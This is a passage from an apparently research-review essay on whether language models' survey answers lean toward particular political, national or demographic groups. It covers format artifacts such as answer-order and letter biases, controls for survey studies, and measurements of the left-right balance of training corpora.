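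Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal overall but closest to conservatives on religion, which is harder to explain. With these weights, a model can switch from liberals to conservatives only in the unusual case where conservatives' support lies between that of liberals and moderates. Weights that vary by topic could explain the switch if religious conservatives wrote an unusually large share of the text on religion.

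### Machine bias

Boelaert and colleagues went further and concluded that models give firm answers with a strong bias whose direction changes at random between topics, which they call machine bias. They were studying whether language models can replace survey respondents. In their account, earlier work held either that models can represent a population or that models have a social bias, meaning that their answers reflect the views of certain groups. Boelaert and colleagues reject both views. Their preprint describes the answers to each question as covering only a small region of social space, and a different region for each question.

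Boelaert and colleagues' argument depends on a strict definition of social bias. *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a French reading note on an early version of the paper, quotes the definition, which requires a researcher to show that the model consistently favours the position of a person or a group. A model whose errors lean toward the young on one question and the old on the next does not meet this definition, however far its answers are from the true survey results. The note also reports that adding a respondent's social characteristics to the question barely changed the answers. Boelaert and colleagues attribute the pattern to the nature of current models and not only to their training data.

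The invented country from the earlier calculations helps show why this is a problem for both explanations of the lean. Group A supports all three policies more than group B does, and support for each policy is between 30 and 80 percent in both groups. A model might support policy 1 in 98 percent of its answers, policy 2 in 5 percent and policy 3 in 97 percent. No fixed mixture of A and B would give answers this firm, or lean toward A on two policies and away from it on the third.

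A unified persona explains the firmness of the opinions but not their pattern, since a character with A's politics should also support policy 2. The character could have an unusual combination of views, as some people do, and happen to like policies 1 and 3 but dislike policy 2. But then each opinion is a separate fact about the character, and knowing the first ten doesn't help predict the eleventh. The persona explanation would predict only that the opinions should stay the same when a question is reworded or appears in another kind of document.

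Firm answers are still common in current models, though firmness varies considerably between developers. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models questions from the European Social Survey, repeating each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77 percent of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 54 percent, and DeepSeek V4 on only 15 percent.

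Machine bias can also arise more simply, without a persona or skewed training text. Suppose a model is trained on perfectly representative text, in which A and B count equally, and post-training then pushes every answer toward the most probable option. The public supports policy 1 by 55 to 45 percent, so the model always answers "support" and looks like a member of A. If 70 percent of A and 20 percent of B support a fourth policy, public support is 45 percent, so the model always answers "oppose" and looks like a member of B. Its answers are firm and far from the public's, and which group they resemble changes with the topic.

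Skewed text would still affect such a model's answers. If A wrote 65 percent of the text, predicted support for the fourth policy would be 52.5 percent and the model would switch to "support". The skew would change the number of topics on which the model's answers agree with A's, but the size of the lean on each topic would no longer be proportional to the difference between the groups. The proportionality test therefore has to use the base model's probabilities, because researchers who apply it to firm answers could reject the skew explanation even where skew is the only cause of the tilt.

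A model can also have a real lean on average even if its direction on single topics looks random. Suppose its deviations average 4 points to the left but typically vary by 30 points either way from question to question. If the variation follows a normal distribution, about 55 percent of questions will show a deviation to the left. That would look like chance in a survey of a dozen questions, but the average lean would be unmistakable over 1,500. Törnberg and Schimmel's results look like a stronger version of this, since their left-leaning models were closer to Democrats on around 60 percent of the Pew questions.

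The type of group studied also matters. Party divides people sharply on many policies, whereas men and women, or people of 30 and 60, often differ by only a few points. A model that is 30 points to the left of the public on a policy may be further left than every age group, and small differences will then decide which age group is closest. Boelaert and colleagues looked for bias toward social groups, so their result is strong evidence that models don't answer as, say, a young graduate would, but weaker evidence that they don't lean toward a political side.

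### Countries, income and age

The lean toward Western countries has the most consistent support. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each World Values Survey question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant a nation was, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70.

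Like Bender and colleagues, Atari and colleagues suspect that the training text over-represents people in rich countries. They summarise the idea as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", where WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Their own figures fit the idea only loosely. GPT resembled nations more closely where a larger share of people use the internet (a correlation of 0.69), but the correlation with income per head was stronger (0.85). GPT was also an outlier among all the nations on two of the 20 main dimensions that summarise the survey. If it lay beyond every nation on those dimensions, the mix of nations in the training text could not be the whole explanation.

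Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tested the role of the training text more directly. They asked GPT-3.5 Instruct, a post-trained model, 47 questions from the same survey and compared its answers with those from 64 countries and territories. In a regression on all five WEIRD traits, national income best predicted how closely a country's answers matched the model's, and being Western came second. Schooling, industry and democracy did not reliably improve the prediction. The model represented East Asia and Russia relatively well.

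Nobody knows how much of the corpus came from each country, so Qi and colleagues used indirect measures. The number of internet users in a country did not correlate with how well the model matched that country. The percentage of people online did not explain why rich and Western countries matched better. A rating of internet freedom explained part of their advantage, but most of it remained. These results appear to count against the idea that each country influences the model in proportion to its number of internet users. However, that number is a poor guide to a country's share of a mostly English corpus, since China and India have far more users than Britain. Qi and colleagues add that the people who judge replies during post-training may also come from countries with a free internet.

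Evidence from other developers' models is similar. According to Williams and colleagues, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), by Durmus and others, found a closer match with Western values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, using the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral foundations. It concluded that US values persist in Chinese models. Shared web text or similar post-training could explain this.

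The study by Wightman and colleagues at Ghent University has the most detail on who within a country resembles the models. It covers 50,116 respondents in 30 countries and 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, income inequality and the rights of gay people. The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. For each question, Wightman and colleagues took the most frequent of a model's 20 answers and measured how closely it matched each respondent's answer, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. They left out any question that at least one model never answered.

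Sweden had the highest average score and Bulgaria the lowest, a gap of 0.09. The next largest gap, 0.051, was between Protestants and Muslims. People who felt most comfortable with their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable. People with more education, white-collar jobs or more interest in politics also tended to score higher, while religious people tended to score lower. Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to give all countries the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly shrank, so they don't simply reflect richer or less religious populations.

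These gaps are real but small compared with the differences between models, whose average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score partly because it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Part of the range between models therefore doesn't reflect their values.

Several of these results are hard to explain just by who writes online. All the questions were in English, yet the models matched Sweden best, not Britain or Ireland. People who spend the most time on the internet matched the models better than average, as we would expect if skewed text were the cause, but so did people who spend the least. When respondents were grouped by type of residence, those on farms or in the countryside scored highest, 0.0145 above average. Pooling 30 countries may explain some of this, because rural respondents may live disproportionately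 in countries that score well for other reasons.

Sweden may rank first because the models' answers are more secular and liberal than those of the average English-language author, and so are closest to those of an unusually secular and liberal public. On questions about gender equality and homosexuality, most of the models either refused to answer or supported equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suggest that these questions could explain the gaps by religion. Much of the models' apparent general resemblance to secular northern Europeans may therefore come from a handful of topics on which developers train their assistants to take a side.

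The claim that models lean toward the young has the weakest support. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that all nine models represented people aged 65 and over poorly. In the European data, the ten models on average matched the youngest and oldest generations least, though the pattern varied by model. The age group a model resembles now depends mainly on the model. If young people had written a disproportionate share of the models' shared training text, all the models should lean the same way.

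These country results come from post-trained assistants, except those of Atari and colleagues, which come from an unspecified version of GPT. They show that assistants' opinions lean toward those of Western, educated people, but not which stage of training produced the lean.

### Whether opinions go together as they do in people

Comparing average answers to each question doesn't show how opinions combine within one person. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine this by having models play whole samples of respondents. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) had models answer as real respondents from three US surveys, each described by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They used two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol.

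The simulated people were far too predictable. Their answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it does among real people. Simulated members of the same party also disagreed too little, and in GPT-6.1-Sol the spread of answers within a party was less than half that among real people.

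The skew explanation predicts correlations between opinions somewhat above the human figure if people who write about politics resemble Converse's candidates for Congress, whose opinions on domestic issues were linked about 2.3 times as strongly as voters'. The correlations from Qwen and Gemma were 1.6 to 3.2 times the human figure, which is roughly similar, though Converse used a different coefficient. GPT-6.1-Sol's were higher, at 4.6 times, but it answered all of a respondent's questions in one go, so its earlier answers could have influenced the later ones.

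The same results count against a strong unified persona. If one character shaped everything a model wrote, simulated Democrats and Republicans would both move toward that character's views, narrowing the gap between them. Bang and colleagues found gaps 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide as the real ones. Any pull toward a common character was weaker than the models' tendency to exaggerate partisanship.

Correlations between a model's opinions can also match human levels for the wrong reason. Raising the temperature or adding life stories to the descriptions lowers the correlations toward human levels, but Bang and colleagues found that this happens because the answers become more random. They compared the simulations with people who had answered the same survey twice, ten days apart. With these changes, Qwen's simulated respondents repeated their answers only 33 to 59 percent as reliably as the real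 ones. Random answering weakens every correlation, so weak links between a model's opinions may only reflect noise.

Models' answers are also excessively coherent outside politics. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer questionnaires that included scales for work performance and engagement. In the median model, the spread of answers to a question was about half the human one, and scales that people treat as distinct merged into a single dimension. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) found that on personality tests, a habit of agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the statement accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. This habit, which has no political content, also makes a model's answers correlate with one another.

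Models can get wrong which opinions go together, as well as how strongly. Williams and colleagues, whose small model matched the human pattern of links poorly, repeated the comparison after grouping the questions into 12 broad topics. The correlation with the human pattern rose from 0.16 to 0.24 for the version instructed to answer as a member of a group, but fell to about zero for the versions trained further on each group's Reddit posts. Bang and colleagues cite a more favourable 2025 result by Ma and Powell, in which models predicted fairly well which attitudes go together in the aggregate. The two findings need not conflict, since a model may predict which opinions tend to go together and still simulate individual people badly.

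None of these studies has a base model fill in whole questionnaires with no description of the respondent. Only that test could show whether some sets of answers are consistently left-wing and others consistently right-wing, as expected if the model imitates a mixture of authors.

### How far the lean points one way

There is good evidence that assistants lean left on most political topics, with exceptions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sorts stances into eight policy issues. Overall, the models it tested favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economic policy, restrictive migration policy and restrictive financial policy. Most had hardly any stance on law and order. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models on the Political Compass, a quiz with an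 economic and a social axis, and varied the format so that models that ignored the content would score near the centre. The larger post-trained models mostly scored on the libertarian left. The paper describes this as a tendency among models that respond reliably to the statements and does not conclude that every model has a stable ideology.

It is less clear whether this lean amounts to a worldview. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ceron and others, which found that most models favour particular policy positions but that there was too little evidence of a consistent ideology across policy areas. This fits the survey results, in which models often disagree with the side they are usually closer to. The assistants resemble particular social groups even less closely. They are somewhat closer to educated, well-off and secular people, but they don't consistently resemble any one age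 group.

Base models lean much less. The four that Santurkar and colleagues tested were closest to moderates and to people with low incomes. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, OLMo 3's base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and the base model Pythia-12B leaned slightly toward restrictive migration policy. Such weak stances could come from a corpus with a fairly even mix of opinions. They could equally come from trouble with the survey format, because a base model that doesn't treat the options as answers to a question will spread its probability over them whatever its corpus contains.

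## Leans created by the format of the question

The format of a survey can also produce a lean on its own. A model may favour the first option on a list, the letter A or the word "no". If the option it favours happens to be the left-leaning one, the result looks like an opinion. Researchers have to rule this out before they attribute a lean to skewed training text or a persona.

### A preference for the letter A

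Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey, covering facts such as sex, income and health insurance. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they measured the probability each model assigned to each lettered option.

People split evenly on some of these questions and very unevenly on others. About half the population is male, but few people have given birth in the past year. A given model's answers, however, were spread out to a similar degree on almost every question. The researchers then shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. A model that responded only to the content would choose each letter equally often across the shuffled versions, but all the models had a substantial bias involving the letter A, and the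 smaller ones often chose it almost every time. The bias was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. Depending on the order in which the two sexes were listed, GPT-2 would seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men.

Averaging over the different orders of the options cancels the preference for a letter. After averaging, the base models split almost evenly on every question, including the one about giving birth. Most people in any plausible group of writers would answer "no" to that question, so a good predictor of the training text would too, however skewed the text was. The even split therefore suggests that the base models' choice of letter had little to do with what the options meant, and we can't infer from it who wrote the corpus.

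The post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4's answers, which matched the population best, were closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

### How an even split can resemble a group

The invented country shows how well a model that answers 50/50 on everything can match a divided group. Support for the three policies averages 75 percent in group A and 35 percent in group B. With two options, the similarity score is 1 minus the difference in support. The 50/50 model differs from A by 25 points on average and from B by 15. The table compares this model with a pure predictor of text in which 65 percent comes from group A, and with a model halfway between the two.

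| Model | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 50/50 on everything | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Predicts the skewed text | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.805 | 0.795 |

The 50/50 model contains no information about either group. It appears to represent B only because B is more divided than A. If everyone in B reversed their opinions, so that support averaged 65 percent, the score would still be 0.85.

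A model that splits its answers 50/50 can also differ from the public. If 70 percent of people support a policy, the model understates support by 20 points, and its error is always toward the less popular side. On a survey where most of the popular positions are conservative, the model would seem to lean left.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real opinion surveys, including the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used. In those polls, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics give the most evenly divided answers within their demographic categories, while people aged 65 and over and widowed people give the least evenly divided. The base models seemed to represent the first groups best and the last two worst, so the apparent match is no evidence of skewed text or of a persona.

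Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the order and labels of the answer options could also explain the post-trained models' shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups. Evenly split answers cannot be the whole reason, because text-davinci-003 answered most questions very firmly. A strong preference for one letter could produce such firm answers, but they would lean left only if the left-leaning options tended to have that letter.

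### Order, wording and the word "no"

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, tested nine post-trained models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They changed the answer options in five ways and the question wording in five ways, and also combined a paraphrase with a reversed list of options. They asked each model each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

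Rupprecht and colleagues reversed the list of options but kept each option's number attached to it, so only its position changed. All nine models favoured options that came last. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it moved from the top of the list to the bottom. A model could still prefer the letter A, because position and label can have separate effects.

In most models, paraphrasing the whole question changed the answers more than replacing a few words with synonyms. Paraphrasing the question and reversing the list of answers together had the largest effect in all but one model. The larger models changed their answers less. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reproduced their original spread of answers exactly on more than half the questions, while the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, did so on fewer than 5 percent. Adding a middle option also moved the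 larger models' answers toward the centre of the scale, so how moderate a model looks depends partly on the options available.

If a questionnaire always lists its options in the same order, a model that favors a particular place in the list can get a political score from that preference alone. According to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a model that always picks the first option on the Political Compass gets an authoritarian score of 4.36 on a scale from −10 to 10. If the list is reversed, it gets an equally large libertarian score. The economic score is about zero either way, because agreement counts as left-wing on half of the economic statements and right-wing on the other half. A preference for one place in the list could therefore produce the libertarian part of the models' usual result, but not the economic part. If the order varies between questions, the same preference would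 produce firm answers with no consistent political direction, which might account for some of the machine bias that Boelaert and colleagues reported.

Shuffling the options does not remove a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same habit in five post-trained models and instead found a tendency to answer "no" in English. When Braun turned English questions with two named options into yes-or-no questions, answers equivalent to the second option, now "no", rose by 31 to 203 percent. When the question asked whether the model disagreed, "no" corresponded to the first option, but four of the five models still chose "no" more often than they had originally chosen the second. The questions concerned legal texts, not politics, and there was no clear pattern in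 German or Polish.

A model's habit of rejecting statements could easily be mistaken for ideology on a political questionnaire. If 25 of 40 statements express a conservative view and 15 a progressive one, a model that rejects all 40 gives left-leaning answers 62.5 percent of the time. Adding the opposite of each statement would bring the figure down to 50 percent.

### Forced choices and open answers

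The Political Compass has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the test had instructed models to pick one of its four answers. Without that instruction, four of the ten post-trained models they tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave valid answers to 76 percent of the 62 statements. Of 100 sampled invalid replies, 95 emphasised that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

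Röttger and colleagues tried some forceful instructions, such as telling the model that the user would lose their job if it didn't comply. GPT-3.5 usually complied, but GPT-4 almost never did. A lean that appears only under such pressure is weak evidence for a persona with firm views. The refusals aren't good evidence against one either, since developers train assistants to avoid taking sides.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write freely, for example in a blog post, while still taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement, so part of the difference may be a general tendency to disagree in free text. Most changes on economic statements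 were to the right, and most on social statements were toward the libertarian side.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such paraphrases, it gave contradictory multiple-choice answers on 23 of the 62 statements. Its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, but stayed on the libertarian left.

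Neither explanation easily accounts for this instability. A persona with settled views should not change its answer when a word is replaced by a synonym. A mixture of authors should not either, unless people who write "thoughts" and people who write "view" hold different opinions about sex. Röttger and colleagues place the models between a stable persona and a shifting set of roles, since some of the models' answers stayed the same under every wording.

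Forcing a choice can also make an indifferent model appear to have a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) re-examined a study that had asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. The earlier study's main findings did not replicate when models could answer that they were indifferent.

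The wording of a question can also influence open answers. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that politically loaded terms and assumptions in a question shifted models' stances in both formats.

### The lean that remains

Larger post-trained models still lean left when researchers control for many of these effects. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 set-ups each, reversing the answers, the labels or both, so that a model that ignored the statements would give left-libertarian answers exactly half the time. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, gave them half the time, which shows that its position near the centre did not reflect moderate views. The share of left-libertarian answers rose with model size in both families, reaching 71 percent on economic statements and 70 percent on social statements for Gemma 3 27B, and 67 and 69 percent for Qwen3-32B.

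These figures are well above chance, but about three answers in ten point the other way. When told to play a left-libertarian, Gemma 3 27B gave matching answers on 84 percent of economic and 94 percent of social statements. Its usual answers are therefore much less consistent than the ones it gives in character.

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on free-text answers. They gave 11 models 89 political statements, each in its original wording, as a paraphrase and as its political opposite, and used ten ways of asking for a response. They subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. A model's lean is half the difference between the two results, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero.

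No model was clearly on the right, and no way of asking moved a post-trained model there, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. The base models scored around zero on average and were much less stable. One version of Llama 2 scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt said "please respond". Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of all answers because their classifier was not confident about the stance, so the results may under-represent ambiguous replies.

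*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports a similar result for real parliamentary motions. Rephrasing the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes, but the overall ideological pattern stayed the same.

Large models are still sensitive to the format. Khan and colleagues tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions about values and opinions. They reversed the answer scale or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their human data.

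These results are compatible, because many individual answers can change while the average stays on the left. The left-leaning average of post-trained models has persisted when researchers shuffled the options, reversed the statements or asked for free-text answers, so it warrants more confidence than claims that a model resembles one country or age group more than another. Those claims depend on much smaller differences, which a change of format could easily reverse.

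Rewording a test can change its conclusions even when models answer both versions very similarly. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the official Political Compass with a reworded version in English, Spanish and French. Agreement between answers to the two versions was 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Yet on the reworded version, four of the five models were reliably further left on economics in Spanish than in English, compared with only Mistral Large on the official one.

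### Controls for a discriminating study

A study that aims to tell skewed text from a persona needs at least five controls.

| Control | Procedure | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised order | Shuffle options and labels separately, then average | A preference for a position or letter | A habit of agreeing or disagreeing |
| Paraphrases | Ask each question in several neutral wordings and report the spread | A result that depends on one phrase | Small differences in meaning between versions |
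| Reversed statements | Pair each statement with its political opposite | A habit of agreeing or disagreeing | Pairs that are not exact opposites |
| Open answers | Let the model write freely, refuse or argue both sides, then classify the text | Opinions that appear only under pressure | Classification errors and the effects of loaded wording |
| Uniform baseline | Subtract the similarity score of a model that splits its answers evenly | Apparent resemblance to divided groups | Real mixtures of authors that happen to split evenly |

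Reversing a statement is harder than it looks. Faulborn and colleagues paired a statement favouring a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections with one calling for a democratic leader who works with parliament. Someone who wants neither kind of leader could reject both without contradiction.

*Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) applies several of these controls to each statement separately. A statement passes only if the model takes the same stance when the statement is paraphrased or the answer labels are inverted, and the opposite stance when the statement is negated or replaced with its political opposite. Six students answered four versions of 50 of the statements, to show how consistent people are on the same test. Without this comparison, a researcher might expect a model to be more consistent than people are.

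The uniform baseline also makes weak signals easier to see. In the invented country, the model halfway between an even split and the pure predictor scores 0.805 for A and 0.795 for B, almost a tie. Subtracting the even split's scores gives +0.055 for A and −0.055 for B, which shows the influence of A's text.

Base models need one more check, because their answers may split evenly once the choices are shuffled. Researchers can include questions that every group answers nearly the same way, such as whether the respondent gave birth in the past year. If a base model also splits evenly on those, its even split on abortion or taxes is not evidence about the opinions in its training text.

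## Measurements of the training text

Survey answers are poor evidence of what a model's training text contains, so several research groups have examined the text itself. If skewed text explains a model's lean, the opinions in that text should lean the same way, and by a similar amount on each topic. There is now good evidence about which way the text leans, but very little about whether it leans as far as the models do.

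### Authors, documents and words

Nobody has a list of the people who wrote a large training corpus. Most corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages. Its languages are the easiest thing to count. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that English made up 42 percent of a release from late 2025, and Russian came second with 6.5 percent. Common Crawl describes English as over-represented and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest websites. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English higher, at 49.5 percent in August 2026, but it counts websites regardless of how many pages each one has.

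A group's shares of the authors, documents and words can differ a great deal. Suppose 60 of 100 authors belong to group A and the rest to group B. If members of A write two documents each and members of B write one, A accounts for 75 percent of the documents. If A's documents are also twice as long, A accounts for 86 percent of the words. A base model learns to predict every word, so the share of words is probably closest to the mixture weight. The match isn't exact, because a long article may express its opinion only once, as a short post does.

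Most demographic figures count the people who write a text, not the words each person contributes. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of Wikipedia's editors identified as male and 14 percent as women. But *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) points out that a small number of editors write most of the content. The gender balance of the words could therefore be quite different from that of the editors.

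Figures for Reddit are less direct measures of the text, because they cover who uses the site and not who posts or how much they write. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26 percent of US adults use Reddit. The figure is about 40 percent among college graduates, 28 percent among people with some college education and 15 percent among those with a high school diploma or less. If each of these groups made up a third of adults, graduates would be 48 percent of Reddit's users. Men, people under 30 and Democrats are also more likely to use the site.

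Reddit influenced GPT-2's corpus mainly through the links its users shared, rather than through their own writing. Gururangan and colleagues examined a public replica of the corpus and found that 1 percent of web domains supplied 75 percent of the documents. The most common domains belonged to large news organisations such as the BBC, The Guardian and The Washington Post. The users' politics could still affect which articles entered the corpus. In 2016, 43 percent of Reddit's users identified as liberal and 19 percent as conservative.

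Common Crawl does not include pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the remaining text. Young Americans vote Democratic more often than older ones, but men do so less often than women. A list of over-represented groups therefore doesn't predict which way a corpus leans unless it includes a weight for each group.

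Much of the web has no individual author. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the self-descriptions of 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, the most common occupations were in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. Most of the sites that mentioned a location were in the United States or Britain. Organisations don't belong to an age group or have a level of education, so dividing the corpus into a survey's demographic groups leaves out a large part of it. Most of that part probably contains no political opinions.

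### What the filters remove

Developers remove much of the raw web crawl before training. The quality filter for GPT-3 was a classifier that scored how closely a page resembled books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit, rather than random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The score is the estimated probability that an article is of high quality.

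Newspapers from richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With everything else equal, a school in an entirely urban county scored about 7 percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county. Doubling local home values added 1 point, as did raising the proportion of graduates by 17 percentage points. Combining these effects, a school in an urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a rural county where 20 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher, but those counties are often more urban and educated too.

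The filter's scores depended far more on an article's topic than on where it came from. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. A filter like this one favours political text much more than it favours text from a particular kind of community.

Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on their websites and found that different filters favoured different kinds of pages, though they did not measure political leanings. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, a filter based on pages popular on Reddit retained 43 percent of pages by game developers, 34 percent by software engineers and 32 percent from news and media sites. A common tool for detecting English retained 32 percent of pages by people who called themselves Christian and 31 percent by missionaries. Another language detector was 2.4 times as likely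 to remove pages associated with East Asia as pages associated with northern Europe, which could contribute to the Western lean even within English text. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers usually combine several.

### Counting left and right

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, measures opinions in the text directly, without trying to identify who wrote it. It covers three model families with public corpora that don't overlap. Falcon 2 was trained on RefinedWeb, Pythia on the Pile, and OLMo 3 first on Dolma 3, a broad corpus, and then on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more heavily filtered one. OLMo 3 is the only one of the three whose post-training data the researchers could also examine.

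Ceron and colleagues drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They left out collections of code and mathematics and discarded text in other languages. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document left or right, the researchers used that label. If one chose left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

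| Dataset | Used for | Documents labelled left or right | Ratio of left to right | Left share of partisan documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pre-training | 6.0% | 1.77 | 64% |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, later pre-training | 4.9% | 1.66 | 62% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 4.5% | 2.27 | 69% |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 6.2% | 2.55 | 72% |
| Example conversations | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.6% | 6.28 | 86% |
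| Preference comparisons | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.3% | 4.46 | 82% |

The last column converts each ratio into something like a mixture weight. Dolma 3 has 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so the left's share is 1.77 ÷ 2.77, or 64 percent. That is almost the same as group A's share of the text in the invented country. If the public were evenly divided between left and right, the left's excess weight would be 0.14. On a policy where support differs by 50 points between the two sides, a pure predictor would differ from the public by 7 points. If the left's share were 86 percent, as in the example conversations, the difference would be 18 points.

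These weights are rough because they are based on counts of documents, not words, and leave out the 94 percent of Dolma 3 that the classifier labelled neutral. The high ratios in the post-training data may partly reflect the lean of earlier chatbots, because such data often includes their replies.

The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of the four pre-training corpora, have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text. This is evidence against quality filters being the main reason the text leans left, though the corpora also differ in other ways.

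The classifier's errors probably make the lean look smaller than it is. On 2,923 news articles labeled by human annotators, it found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, and it mostly mistook the rest for neutral. If it missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates and made no other mistakes, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2.25, making 69 percent of the two groups combined left-leaning. On a small set of documents from a training corpus, the gap was narrower, at 89 and 81 percent.

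Mislabelling neutral documents could matter more, because there are so many of them. In the news test, the classifier labelled 14 percent of neutral articles as partisan. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be far lower, since it labelled only 6 percent of the Dolma 3 sample as partisan. But even a 1 percent error rate would produce about 4,500 of the sample's 28,456 partisan labels. The smaller test contained no neutral documents, so it can't show how often the classifier mislabels them.

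As a check, Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from 94 well-known US news outlets. In Dolma 3, 85 percent of these articles came from left-leaning outlets, and the figures for RefinedWeb and Dolmino 3 were similar. The count includes only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, although they describe the estimate as free of the classifier. Also, 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning, so a corpus with the same number of articles from each outlet would already get 79 percent of them from left-leaning outlets. The check therefore confirms the direction of the lean but adds little evidence about its size.

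### Eight policy issues

A ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text can hide differences between topics. Ceron and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge whether documents supported or opposed each of eight broad policies. They compared its judgments with human labels for 200 documents. On average, 78 percent of its labels for a given stance were correct, and it found 84 percent of the documents with that stance. People also find the task hard, and two annotators agreed well on environmental protection but only moderately on budget cuts.

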